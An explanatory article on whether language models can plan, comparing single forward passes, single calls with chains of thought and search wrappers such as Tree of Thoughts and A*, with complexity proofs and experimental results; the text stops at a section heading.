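# Scaffolding and search wrappers as a route around the planning limits of language models

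## One forward pass, one model call and a wrapper around many calls

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. Developers now often put a second program around the model, which sends it requests, runs the code or commands that come back, keeps the results and chooses the next request. Developers call this program a scaffold or a harness, and "wrapper" covers both. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are models inside wrappers.

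Wrappers complicate a long-running dispute about whether language models can plan. The dispute bears on safety because some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network in stages, take planning. To bound the danger, safety testers would have to show that no system built on a model can plan, not just that the model itself cannot. Anyone with access to the model can write a wrapper, and the wrapper may supply exactly what the model lacks. If a model plans badly when tested alone or in a single wrapper, that is evidence that the model cannot plan, but testers still have to argue that no other system built on it could. People can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a model with planning done by a search program or by the engineer who wrote that program.

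### Three levels

The smallest unit of computation here is the forward pass, one run of the network that takes in the text so far and produces the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers, and engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network.

A model call is one request to the model. It may produce thousands of tokens, each with its own forward pass. In "reasoning" models, many of those tokens form a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer and can refer back to as it writes. A wrapper makes many model calls and does other things between them, such as running a test or looking up what happened an hour ago.

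We can infer little about a model call from a result about one forward pass, or about a wrapper from a result about one call. Much of the disagreement over planning comes from confusing the three.

### What one pass can work out

Suppose a question needs five look-ups, each starting from the result of the one before, such as finding Ann's manager, then that person's manager, and so on up. Within a forward pass, a layer can use only what lower layers have already computed, so each look-up has to happen in a higher layer than the one before. The pass ends when the layers run out. A wider network can do more things at once, but it still has to do these look-ups in order.

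A network could cover more than one step per layer. For example, it could work out everybody's manager's manager in parallel, then double the jump at the next layer, and so follow a long chain in relatively few layers. But the number of layers is finite, and problems can be arbitrarily long. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys formal versions of this limit.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs to measure how many steps this comes to in practice. A star graph has a central node with several branches of equal length. The model gets the list of connections and the name of the node at the end of one branch, and must name the first node on the path from the centre to that end. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the only way to beat guessing is to trace the connections along a branch, and each extra node adds a step.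 The model has to answer immediately, without written working.

An eight-layer network that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch reached three steps. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached five after fine-tuning (further training on the task), as did the open model Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that outsiders cannot fine-tune, reached seven with its reasoning switched off and a few solved examples in the prompt. The standard is lenient, because Xu and colleagues count a depth as reached once accuracy is detectably above chance. When they instead trained models to write out the backtracking, the models solved twenty-step graphs, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates.

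The seven-step limit is not fixed. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small networks to handle at least 15 steps in a single pass by mixing short and long problems. Models trained on five-step graphs also stayed above chance at up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. Much of the limit therefore comes from what models learn when the only feedback is whether the final answer is right. Developers could probably train models to plan somewhat deeper in a single pass, at least on a task this regular, and later models may do better without such training. The experiment still supports the claim that a very large increase in model size added only a few steps.

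Researchers who look inside the network have found a different sort of foresight. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features (patterns of internal activity that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit". The second line ended in "rabbit". In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and in 70% of cases the line ended in the injected word. The earlier words of the line changed to lead up to it. The team had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). They found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.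 Their method may have missed some, or the model may often improvise.

Open models seem to do less of this. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for planning, under which an internal representation must cause a later word and also shape the words leading up to it. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 met this standard at short range, choosing "an" over "a" because "accountant" was coming. In couplets, intervening at the end of the first line could change the rhyme, but the words in between did not lead into the new rhyme any better than the original words had.

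In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three model families at sizes up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could decode information about the coming rhyme from the network's state at the line break. Overwriting that state redirected the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of samples. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B made almost no use of the information at the line break and instead drew on the first line's last word when they produced the rhyme. Being able to decode a future word from a network's state is therefore weak evidence that the model is planning.

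Choosing an end word and writing towards it is a limited kind of planning. It involves one target, on average about eight tokens away in Ma and Rui's couplets, and no series of actions in which each changes what is possible next.

### What one call adds

Later passes can use the internal results of earlier ones, but each layer reads only from the layer below, so this adds no depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. Its experiments used a task much like following a cup through a long series of swaps. Small networks with a chain of thought answered correctly at every length, but fell to chance when the chain was erased. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that written steps helped on benchmarks whose steps have to happen in order, but not on those a shallow network can handle.

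The gain can be very large. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a standard test in which a planner restacks towers of labelled blocks. The model had one solved example and used its own chain of thought, with no wrapper. For some tasks with over 100 goal blocks, it found the shortest possible plans, which were hundreds of actions long. The paper shows that these tasks have the same underlying structure as a generalised star graph, so the result is roughly comparable with the seven silent steps, though the models and instances differ.

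The Blocksworld result calls for caution. Across the series, the model produced a valid plan for only about 58% of tasks. Each goal block was also in its own tower, so the problem split into independent parts. When Bohnet and colleagues put two goal blocks in each tower, the valid plans were about 25 to 35% longer than optimal. Even so, the depth of a single forward pass is the wrong basis for judging what a reasoning model can do in one call, because a call includes many passes.

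### What a wrapper adds

A chain of thought usually follows one line of reasoning. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with search that keeps a frontier, a stock of partial solutions it can return to. If an early step was bad, a single chain may never recover, whereas a search can drop that branch and try another. A wrapper can also run a proposed program to check whether it crashes, and keep an exact record outside the model's text.

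For working systems, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. They divide the harness into six parts:

- what the model gets to see
- how the program assembles the text for each call
- the control loop
- the permitted actions
- stored state
- checking and oversight

On their account, success depends on how the model and harness fit together, which makes it hard to credit either one alone. The boundary between the two also shifts as developers increasingly train models to do things that wrappers used to do. A reasoning model can try an idea in its chain of thought, find the mistake and back up within one call.

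### A planning task and its five jobs

A planning task consists of a start state, a set of allowed actions and a goal. Solving it means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

In a simple example, a van and a parcel start at a depot, and the goal is to deliver the parcel to a customer's house. The three available actions are *load*, which puts the parcel in the van if both are in the same place; *drive*, which takes the van from the depot to the house or back; and *unload*, which takes the parcel out of the van. The plan is load, drive, unload. Of the 27 possible sequences of three actions, repeats included, only this one works.

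With twenty parcels and room in the van for all of them, a sensible planner needs 41 actions: twenty loads, one drive and twenty unloads. The van can be in two places and each parcel in three (the depot, the house or the van), so there are 2 × 3²⁰, or about seven billion, possible situations. A program that tries actions blindly may have to go through a large share of them.

Solving such a task by search involves five jobs.

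1. **Setting up the problem.** Somebody has to decide that the world consists of a van, some parcels and two places, and write down what each action does.
2. **Proposing steps.** This may mean one action at a time or a complete plan.
3. **Judging them.** A verifier is a program that checks a finished plan or answer and never accepts a wrong one; here it would simulate the deliveries. A critic is anything that judges a candidate and may be wrong, often another call to a language model.
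4. **Remembering what was tried.** Without a record, the search can drive the van back and forth for ever.
5. **Choosing what to try next.** The search can continue from the current situation, return to an earlier one or stop.

In a single call with a chain of thought, the user does the first job and the model does the other four. In a wrapper, the jobs can be divided in almost any way. For example, the builder may write the rules of the delivery world by hand, a verifier may do the judging, and a conventional search routine may do the remembering and choosing, so that the model only suggests actions.

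Setup is the easiest job to overlook because it ends before the system starts running, but it can contain most of the plan. A builder who writes "load every parcel before you drive" into the prompt has already solved the twenty-parcel task, whatever the model does.

### A fair test of who plans

Suppose a model solves the twenty-parcel task with a wrapper but fails it in a single call. Determining where the planning came from takes three runs on the same set of tasks.

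One run gives the model alone the same token budget as the whole wrapped system, counting every call, including those to critics. If the lone model does as well, the wrapper helped only by using more computation. *Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that, for certain graph problems, matching one long chain of thought can take an enormous number of very short ones, so a comparison that allows the lone model only short, separate attempts is biased against it. Wei and colleagues want a standard way of reporting computation in search experiments, partly so that readers can make this kind of comparison.

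Another run keeps the wrapper but replaces the model with something trivial, such as a routine that picks legal actions at random. If the tasks still get solved, the model wasn't contributing much, and the planning came from the search, the verifier and the set-up. This would certainly happen with one parcel, because that world has only six possible situations and a wrapper with a memory would reach the goal almost at once. Success there is therefore no evidence about the model. With twenty parcels, random proposals would very likely fail on any reasonable budget, so a model that still got the wrapper to the goal would deserve some credit.

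The remaining run is the full system, with the model and wrapper together. If it clearly beats both of the others, neither extra tokens nor the search alone can explain the result. The improvement then depends on both the model's proposals and the wrapper's bookkeeping.

Even then, the comparison doesn't show how much the builder contributed, because both runs that use the wrapper include the builder's work. A random proposer may succeed because the search is clever or because a person described the problem so well that hardly any search was left to do. To find out which, someone has to read the prompts and code or try the wrapper, unchanged, on a task its builders did not have in mind.

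## A proof that simple calls in a loop can search where one pass cannot

Running a model with and without its wrapper can show that the wrapper helped on particular tasks, but not that the model would always have needed it. A mathematical argument comes closer to showing this for one simple search problem. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove that a loop of trivial calls can solve a problem that no transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a fixed number of layers can solve in one pass on every input. The proof rests on a conjecture that complexity theorists widely believe but have not proved. Gai, Block and Risteski also trained models on the records of wrapped systems to see whether a model could learn to work without the wrapper.

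### Searching a six-node graph by hand

A directed graph is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows, or edges. The reachability problem is to decide whether you can get from one node, s, to another, t, by following the arrows. Any planning task has this form if you draw every possible situation as a node and every action as an arrow.

An example graph has nodes s, a, b, c, d and t, with arrows s→a, s→b, b→a, b→c, c→t and d→t. The model can only answer whether there is an arrow from one given node to another. The loop around it keeps a set of visited nodes and a frontier, the nodes reached in the last round. In each round, the loop queries the model about every possible arrow from a frontier node to an unvisited node.

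| Round | Frontier | Questions | Arrows found | Visited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | 5 | s→a, s→b | s, a, b |
| 2 | a, b | 6 | b→c | s, a, b, c |
| 3 | c | 2 | c→t | s, a, b, c, t |
| 4 | t | 1 | none | s, a, b, c, t |

The frontier is now empty, so the loop stops after 14 questions. It has visited t, so it returns "yes". Without the arrow from c to t, round 3 would have found nothing, and the loop would have returned "no" after 13 questions. The arrow from d to t would not have helped, because no arrow leads to d.

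This procedure is breadth-first search. After k rounds, the visited set contains exactly the nodes within k arrows of s, so the final answer is always right. A node joins the frontier at most once, so a graph with N nodes requires at most N² questions. The loop stores three yes-or-no marks per node (visited, in the current frontier, in the next frontier) and a few counters.

### AC0, TC0 and NL

The proof compares three classes of problems. A problem is in AC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it at every input size, using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input size n (as n² or n³, but not as 2ⁿ). TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Both kinds of circuit resemble a transformer's forward pass.

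NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. To solve reachability this way, the machine stores only its current node and a count of its steps, and guesses which arrow to follow next. The answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to t. On a graph with a million nodes, this takes about 20 bits for the node and 20 for the count.

The classes are nested: AC0 ⊆ TC0 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P. L is NL without the guessing, and P is everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Only the first inclusion is known to be strict, because TC0 circuits can determine whether the number of ones in the input is odd and AC0 circuits can't. Nobody has ruled out that the other four classes are equal, though hardly anyone expects it.

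### The argument step by step

1. **Looking up an edge is in AC0.** For each pair of nodes, the circuit has a small group of gates that outputs 1 if the question names that pair and the graph has that arrow. One OR gate combines the results. A very weak model can therefore answer the loop's questions.
2. **Reachability is NL-complete.** Reachability is in NL, and every other problem in NL can be turned into a reachability problem. Each node stands for one complete state of the guessing machine, and each arrow for a step that it could take. There are only polynomially many states because the machine has so little memory. An AC0 circuit can do the conversion, so the conversion can't smuggle in any of the hard work.
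3. **A fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0.** This assumes limited numerical precision. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0.
4. **A very short chain of thought doesn't help.** Suppose the model may write a number of tokens proportional to log n. With two symbols and log₂ n tokens, there are only n possible chains. A bigger vocabulary or a larger multiple gives a higher power of n, which is still polynomial. One circuit can check all the possible chains in parallel for the one that the model would really write, at a cost of two extra layers.
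5. **The two sides separate.** If such a transformer solved reachability on every graph, a TC0 circuit could too, and by step 2 every problem in NL would be in TC0. So if NL is not contained in TC0, no such transformer exists.

Step 4 comes from *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025). The loop's success in step 1 is unconditional, but the transformer's failure in step 5 depends on the conjecture.

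### How long a chain of thought has to be

The limit in step 4 is severe. Describing a 1,000-node graph takes a million yes-or-no entries, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. The theorem allows any fixed multiple of that logarithm, but the limit still grows very slowly as graphs get larger. Reasoning models write far more than this limit allows, especially on harder problems.

The limit disappears with longer chains of thought. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with a given number of written steps can compute whatever a circuit with that many gates can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) states that a polynomial number of steps captures exactly the class P, which includes reachability. One model call can therefore, in principle, do everything the loop does.

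The search can also be efficient. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) gives a two-layer transformer that runs depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before backing up, in a number of steps proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) extend this to textbook algorithms generally in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*. A program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer needs about t tokens, multiplied by a small power of a logarithm. Some of their constructions use modified transformers, and all of them show only that suitable weights could exist, not that training would find them.

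Searching a graph may also require a number of steps roughly proportional to its size. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as a system that can use only a limited amount of information to produce each new token. Under that assumption, deciding whether one node can be reached from another takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to the number of edges. When they tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its token use rose roughly linearly with the size of the problem, and its performance fell substantially when they capped its reasoning too low. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on graphs of 5 to 35 nodes did no better than chance without written steps on all but the smallest graphs, but answered perfectly with a long enough chain of steps.

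### Every input, of any size

Reachability is hard for a single pass in the worst case, but many graphs are much easier. In a large random graph where half of all possible arrows exist, you can almost always get from s to t in two steps. An AC0 circuit can check for such a path by trying every possible middle node. A model could answer correctly on nearly every graph anyone would give it without contradicting the theorem.

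The proof also depends on graphs of unlimited size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model's depth only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of nodes, using the same doubling trick that finds everybody's manager's manager in parallel. By their count, 32 layers are enough for any graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion nodes. But their construction requires n³ blank tokens for a graph of n nodes. That is about two million tokens for the smaller graph and around 10²⁸ for the larger one, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning. In trained models, however, the best result that Xu and colleagues measured was seven steps without writing any out.

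### Training a model on a wrapper's records

If a model could learn to imitate a wrapper, the wrapper would be only a temporary advantage. Gai and colleagues tested whether a model could do this by running a small model in a wrapper and training a "student" on records of the runs. At test time, the student worked without the wrapper, in one call.

In the first experiments, the model and the student were both two-layer transformers with 0.68 million parameters. One task was to write strings of 64 brackets, of four kinds, in which every opening bracket is closed in the right order. The other was Sokoban, where a player pushes one box onto a target, on a 5×5 grid with up to three walls. Gai and colleagues also made an unfamiliar test set for each task, reversing how common the four kinds of bracket were and favouring Sokoban puzzles with longer solutions.

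They used two main wrappers. The first had the model propose a step, estimated the model's chance of finishing correctly from there, and tended to undo steps that lowered the chance. The second ran A*, a standard search algorithm that always continues from the position with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining. The model picked two moves to consider at each position. With A*, the system solved 99% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones.

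The students did much worse. Those trained from scratch on the records performed worse than the original model, and those that started from the original model performed about as well as it did. Twenty times as many records, longer training and different mixtures of data made little difference. Larger students did better, and the largest outperformed the first wrapper. No student matched A*, although its lead shrank from 65 percentage points to 13.

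Gai and colleagues suggest that the small students could not represent the wrapper's computation, as one would expect from the theorem. The experiments give only weak support for this. A 5×5 grid has at most 600 arrangements of player and box, so the problem is bounded in size. The students of A* also wrote out the whole search before giving a plan, and the theorem doesn't cover such long chains of thought. Their failure may reflect what a tiny network learns from such records more than what it could represent.

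The comparison was also uneven in places. The first wrapper could estimate the chance of success from a single random attempt when generating records, but it used 1,000 attempts during evaluation. The students were therefore trained on records from a noisier version of the wrapper than the one they were compared with. The exact verifier for Sokoban also runs a breadth-first search to check whether the puzzle is still solvable, so a student without the verifier lacks that search as well as the wrapper's loop.

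A simpler wrapper narrowed the gap between the wrapped model and the best student. The verifier only flagged a wrong bracket, and the wrapper deleted the last four. On familiar strings, the wrapped model got 99.6% right and the best student 97.0%, but the original model already got 94.7% right unaided. On unfamiliar strings, where there was more to gain, the wrapped model got 87.3% right and the best student 68.0%.

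Gai and colleagues tested another task, simplifying arithmetic expressions with 20 operators, modulo 11. They trained models to write only the first part of the 20-step solution. Accuracy rose sharply between 18 and 19 written steps, where the model alone fully caught up with its wrapped version. The wrapper had unusual access to the solution. It compared 16 proposals with the true next step and kept one that matched, so its results show how much a model gains from having its proposals checked against the correct answer.

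### Competition mathematics

The most realistic test ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics problems with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The wrapper, Branching, arranges calls in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem, and each call above reads several attempts and writes a new solution. No verifier checks the solutions. With four branches at each of three levels, the tree takes 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls.

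The wrapped model reached 43.6%, compared with about 31% for one ordinary call. Students of the same size, trained to write the tree's contents in a single call, levelled off near 36%. Updating more of the student's parameters added about two points, but switching to the 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. However, the larger model would probably have solved more of the problems before any training, so its success doesn't prove that it had learned to do the wrapper's search in a single call. Reasoning mode was off, so the experiment also doesn't compare 85 calls with one long chain of thought.

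Sometimes the records are too long for the student's context window. Gai and colleagues also tried Branching on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematical proofs. Trees of five to seven calls gave no clear benefit. A 40-call tree clearly helped, but its records ran to about 1.4 million tokens, and the student's intended context window was 262,000 tokens.

### Cases where a same-size model learned the wrapper's behaviour

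Two other groups had more success with different training methods. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, used a wrapper that calls the model twice, first to draft a label for a text and then to check it against similar examples. On predicting criminal charges from Chinese case descriptions, Qwen3-8B scored 55.3 alone, 60.2 in the wrapper, and 69.5 alone after training to imitate its own behaviour in the wrapper. Putting the trained model back in the wrapper lowered its score slightly. But the training also used correctly labelled examples. On a second task, classifying chemical reactions, ordinary reinforcement learning with the labels and no wrapper reached 90.0%, against 90.8% for their method, so most of the improvement there probably came from the labels.

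In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied complete agents that edit spreadsheets, operate apps and predict the ingredients of chemical reactions. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23.3% in a minimal loop and 41.7% in wrappers tailored to each kind of task. After training, it averaged 44.3% in the minimal loop alone. That loop still let the model run commands and see the results, so the training did not compress everything into one call.

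Their failed attempts are relevant to the Sokoban result. On the chemistry task, training the model on its own wrapped runs left its score unchanged at 12%. Training it on the wrapped runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, lowered the score to 3%, partly because the smaller model kept trying to use tools that existed only in the wrapper. The score rose to 30% when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each step as the smaller model proposed it and rewrote the bad ones using guidance taken from the wrapper. Review without that guidance didn't raise the score, so the stronger model's help can't explain the gain by itself.

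A student model of the same size can therefore fail to learn a behaviour from raw records but still be able to learn it another way. This makes the failures of Gai and colleagues' student models weaker evidence of a limit on what those models could represent. However, the wrappers in *Harness-Zero* mostly taught habits, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it and checking the file afterwards. On the chemistry task, where the wrapper also supplied specialist knowledge and ran checks, the trained model scored below the wrapped model's 38%. These results don't show that a small model can absorb a long search.

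### Who searches in the proof

The model in the proof does almost none of the five jobs in a planning task. The loop selects which edge to query, records the visited nodes and chooses where to go next, and a person has already described the problem as a graph. One line of ordinary code could replace the model without changing any answer, so the loop does all the searching. The proof is therefore not evidence that language models search well in a loop. It also doesn't show that they need one, since the strongest current models can already do a good deal of planning in a single call.

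The loop also has an easier job than most planners. N² questions is a modest number when all the nodes are already listed, but a short description can imply an enormous graph. The twenty-parcel delivery task has seven billion situations, so N² is roughly 5 × 10¹⁹. Asking only about legal actions would greatly reduce the number of questions. But to avoid visiting most of the situations, something in the system has to judge which steps are worth trying, and the model in the proof never does.

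## Tree of Thoughts on the Game of 24

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model both to propose the steps of a search and to judge which were worth trying. Its best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. On a set of fairly hard puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 4% with a chain of thought and 74% with this search wrapper. The result is weaker evidence that a wrapper can supply planning that a model lacks than the gap suggests, because the game is very small and later work found that a single call to the same model could do about as well.

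### Propose, label and keep the best

A "thought" in this method is a piece of text that is short enough for the model to suggest several good versions and long enough for it to judge whether each is promising. In the Game of 24, a thought is one equation, along with the numbers left over. Each equation turns two numbers into one, so every puzzle takes exactly three. The program works in rounds:

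1. It gives the model the remaining numbers and asks for possible next equations.
2. For each resulting set of numbers, it asks the model whether they can still make 24. The model answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times and turns the labels into a score.
3. It keeps the *b* sets with the highest scores and drops the others.
4. It repeats this until it has three equations.

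Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. The first request might produce these six equations, among others:

| First equation | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes, (19 − 13) × 4 |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |

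A perfect critic would label the top four "sure" and the other two "impossible". With *b* = 5, the program would keep all four good sets and one bad one. From 4, 4 and 10, the model might then suggest 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, or 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10. No operation on 8 and 10 gives 24, so a good critic would reject that pair. In the last round, 4 × 6 = 24 gives the full solution, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

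To label a set "sure", the model has to try a few sums and find a solution, so the critic does part of the solving. The program also never backtracks in this game. Sharon (2026) classifies it as beam search in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*. If the critic wrongly rejects every set that leads to a solution, the program can't return to those sets and fails to solve the puzzle.

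### A search space of 3,888 sequences

Four numbers form six pairs. Each pair gives up to six results, because order matters in subtraction and division, so there are at most 36 possible first equations. The three numbers left then allow up to 18 equations, and the final two allow up to six, for a maximum of 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. Other researchers use different counting methods and get totals between about 1,500 and 13,000, but a short program can try them all in well under a second. A conventional planner could search even fewer. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that a search that discards positions containing nothing new could skip 88.2% of the game's states on average.

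GPT-4 struggled because a chain of thought has to commit to a first equation before exploring what follows, not because the search was large. Most first equations make it impossible to reach 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, only seven of the 36 possible first equations leave numbers that can still make 24. Yao and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought had already failed after the first equation. The worked examples in their prompt made this worse by showing three correct equations in a row and never a failed attempt followed by another try.

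### The results from 2023

Yao and colleagues used the puzzles ranked 901 to 1,000 on a website that orders 1,362 puzzles by how long people take to solve them. The call counts for Tree of Thoughts come from later work or are estimates, as explained below.

| Method | Calls per puzzle | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 1 | 7.3% |
| One chain of thought | 1 | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 100 | 9.0% |
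| Revising wrong answers | up to 10 rounds | 27% |
| Any of 100 direct answers correct | 100 | 33% |
| Any of 100 chains correct | 100 | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, *b* = 1 | about 30 (estimate) | 45% |
| Tree of Thoughts, *b* = 5 | about 109 | 74% |

*Algorithm of Thoughts* (Sel, Al-Tawaha and colleagues, 2024) reports 109 calls. With *b* = 5, the program makes one proposal call in the first round and five in each of the other two, or 11 in total. The remaining 98 or so must be judgements by the critic, about nine-tenths of all calls. With *b* = 1, the program makes only three proposal calls, so the same ratio gives about 30 calls in total.

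With *b* = 1, the program keeps only one set of numbers per round, so it does little tree search, but the model still solved 45% of the puzzles. More than half of the improvement over a chain of thought therefore came from having the model compare several equations before committing to one. Keeping five sets added another 29 percentage points.

Extra tokens don't explain the improvement. A hundred chains of thought used about 6,700 output tokens per puzzle, compared with 5,500 for the tree. The chains also had an advantage, because Yao and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of the 100 answers was correct, while the tree had to rely on the model's own labels to guide its search. But this comparison gives the model without the tree 100 short attempts rather than one long one, which is the bias that *Let Me Think!* warns about.

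Yao and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, in each role. When GPT-4 proposed the equations and GPT-3.5 judged them, the system solved 64% of the puzzles. The reverse arrangement solved 31%, and GPT-3.5 in both roles solved 19%, so proposing was the bottleneck. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) states the same finding more generally in its subtitle, "Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination". A weak judge may have done little harm here because the judging is easy. By the end of the second round, the judge only has to say whether two numbers can make 24.

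### The same game in one call

Sel and colleagues put the search into the prompt. They gave GPT-4 five worked examples in which someone tries a first equation, explores what follows, gives up and tries another. With a single call per puzzle, GPT-4 then solved 71% of the puzzles, against 69% for Tree of Thoughts in their comparison. Each call used about 1,000 output tokens, less than a fifth of what Tree of Thoughts used. The success rate was 78% when they included puzzles where the model found a solution but failed to write it up properly. The model also visited fewer positions than the depth-first search that the examples imitated, so it was probably guiding the search and not just copying a procedure.

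GPT-4 could therefore already search this game in one call, and its original 4% score mostly reflected a prompt that didn't elicit search. But GPT-3.5 solved only 3% of games with the search prompt. Fine-tuning it on 900 examples of such searches raised its score to 63%, while fine-tuning on 900 ordinary chains of thought raised it only to 12%.

Reasoning models search in their chain of thought without being shown how. Their results on this game in 2025 were still uneven:

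- *PEA* (2025) tested the 100 puzzles on which Tree of Thoughts did worst. OpenAI's o1 solved 60 of them with a chain of thought.
- In *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025), o1 solved 73% of an easier set and 27% of a harder one. Its usual mistake was to conclude that a puzzle had no solution. Some newer models got stuck in apparently endless chains of reasoning.
- In *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 86% of an easier set and 65% of a harder one. OpenAI's o3 solved 85% and 22%, and DeepSeek R1 62% and 32%.

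Scores from different puzzle sets aren't comparable, so these models shouldn't be ranked against GPT-4's 74%. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports 99.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and cheaper model, on yet another set. Its wrapper was light, using an average of 1.13 "perspectives" per puzzle, and the figure comes from a single run. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Given the long Blocksworld plans that Gemini 3 Pro produced in one call, current models would probably do considerably better. Researchers are still refining the tree on this game, with *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reaching 81%, but the game is no longer a good test of whether a model needs a tree.

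### How accurate the critic has to be

On 5×5 crosswords, Yao and colleagues found that a poor critic can keep the search from finding solutions. This version did backtrack, abandoning a branch whenever GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had no possible answer. It got 60% of words right, against 15.6% for a chain of thought, and completed four of 20 puzzles. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words because they were rare, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". When Yao and colleagues stopped the program from abandoning branches, it came across the full solution to three puzzles that the normal version couldn't solve. However, it got only 41.5% of words right overall, because it wasted steps on hopeless branches.

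Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a critic has to be. They had a small open model, CodeLlama-13B, write database queries and short Python programs for school-level maths problems. They compared three ways of using a critic:

- **Re-ranking:** the model writes several complete programs and the critic picks one.
- **Iterative correction:** the model revises its program for up to ten rounds, guided by the critic's scores.
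- **Tree search:** the model builds the program one line or clause at a time. To judge a partial program, the system has the model complete it and the critic score the results.

Chen and colleagues first simulated critics of different quality by scoring each program against the correct answer and reversing some of the scores at random. When the critic was right at most 80% of the time, tree search did worse than both alternatives. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them.

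Real critics mostly fell short of this. Given one correct and one incorrect database query, GPT-4-Turbo picked the correct one about 76% of the time, though its accuracy on the maths programs was 94%. GPT-3.5 picked the correct query about 65% of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when Chen and colleagues ran each query, rejected any that crashed and gave the critic the output of the rest.

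Even then, tree search wasn't reliably better than re-ranking. On Spider, one of the two sets of database questions, tree search scored 67.5% with the best real critic, while re-ranking scored 70.3%. With a perfect critic, tree search scored higher, at 76.2% to 71.0%. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. On the harder set of database questions, with the improved GPT-3.5 critic, it took 263 seconds per question, compared with 18 for re-ranking.

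Tree search needs a better critic than re-ranking does because it acts on the critic's scores before the answer is complete. Chen and colleagues found that once a bad partial program got a high score, the search kept extending it and hardly explored anything else. Re-ranking risks only one bad choice because it uses the critic only at the end, to pick from programs generated without it.

The 90% threshold comes from one small generator on two kinds of task, so it isn't universal. The simulated critics also made random mistakes, whereas real critics tend to repeat the same mistake, such as preferring a program that looks plausible. This difference could move the threshold either way. Still, Wei and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that tree search helps most where a program can reliably check the final answer, and adds little where nothing can.

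### Why more search can lower accuracy

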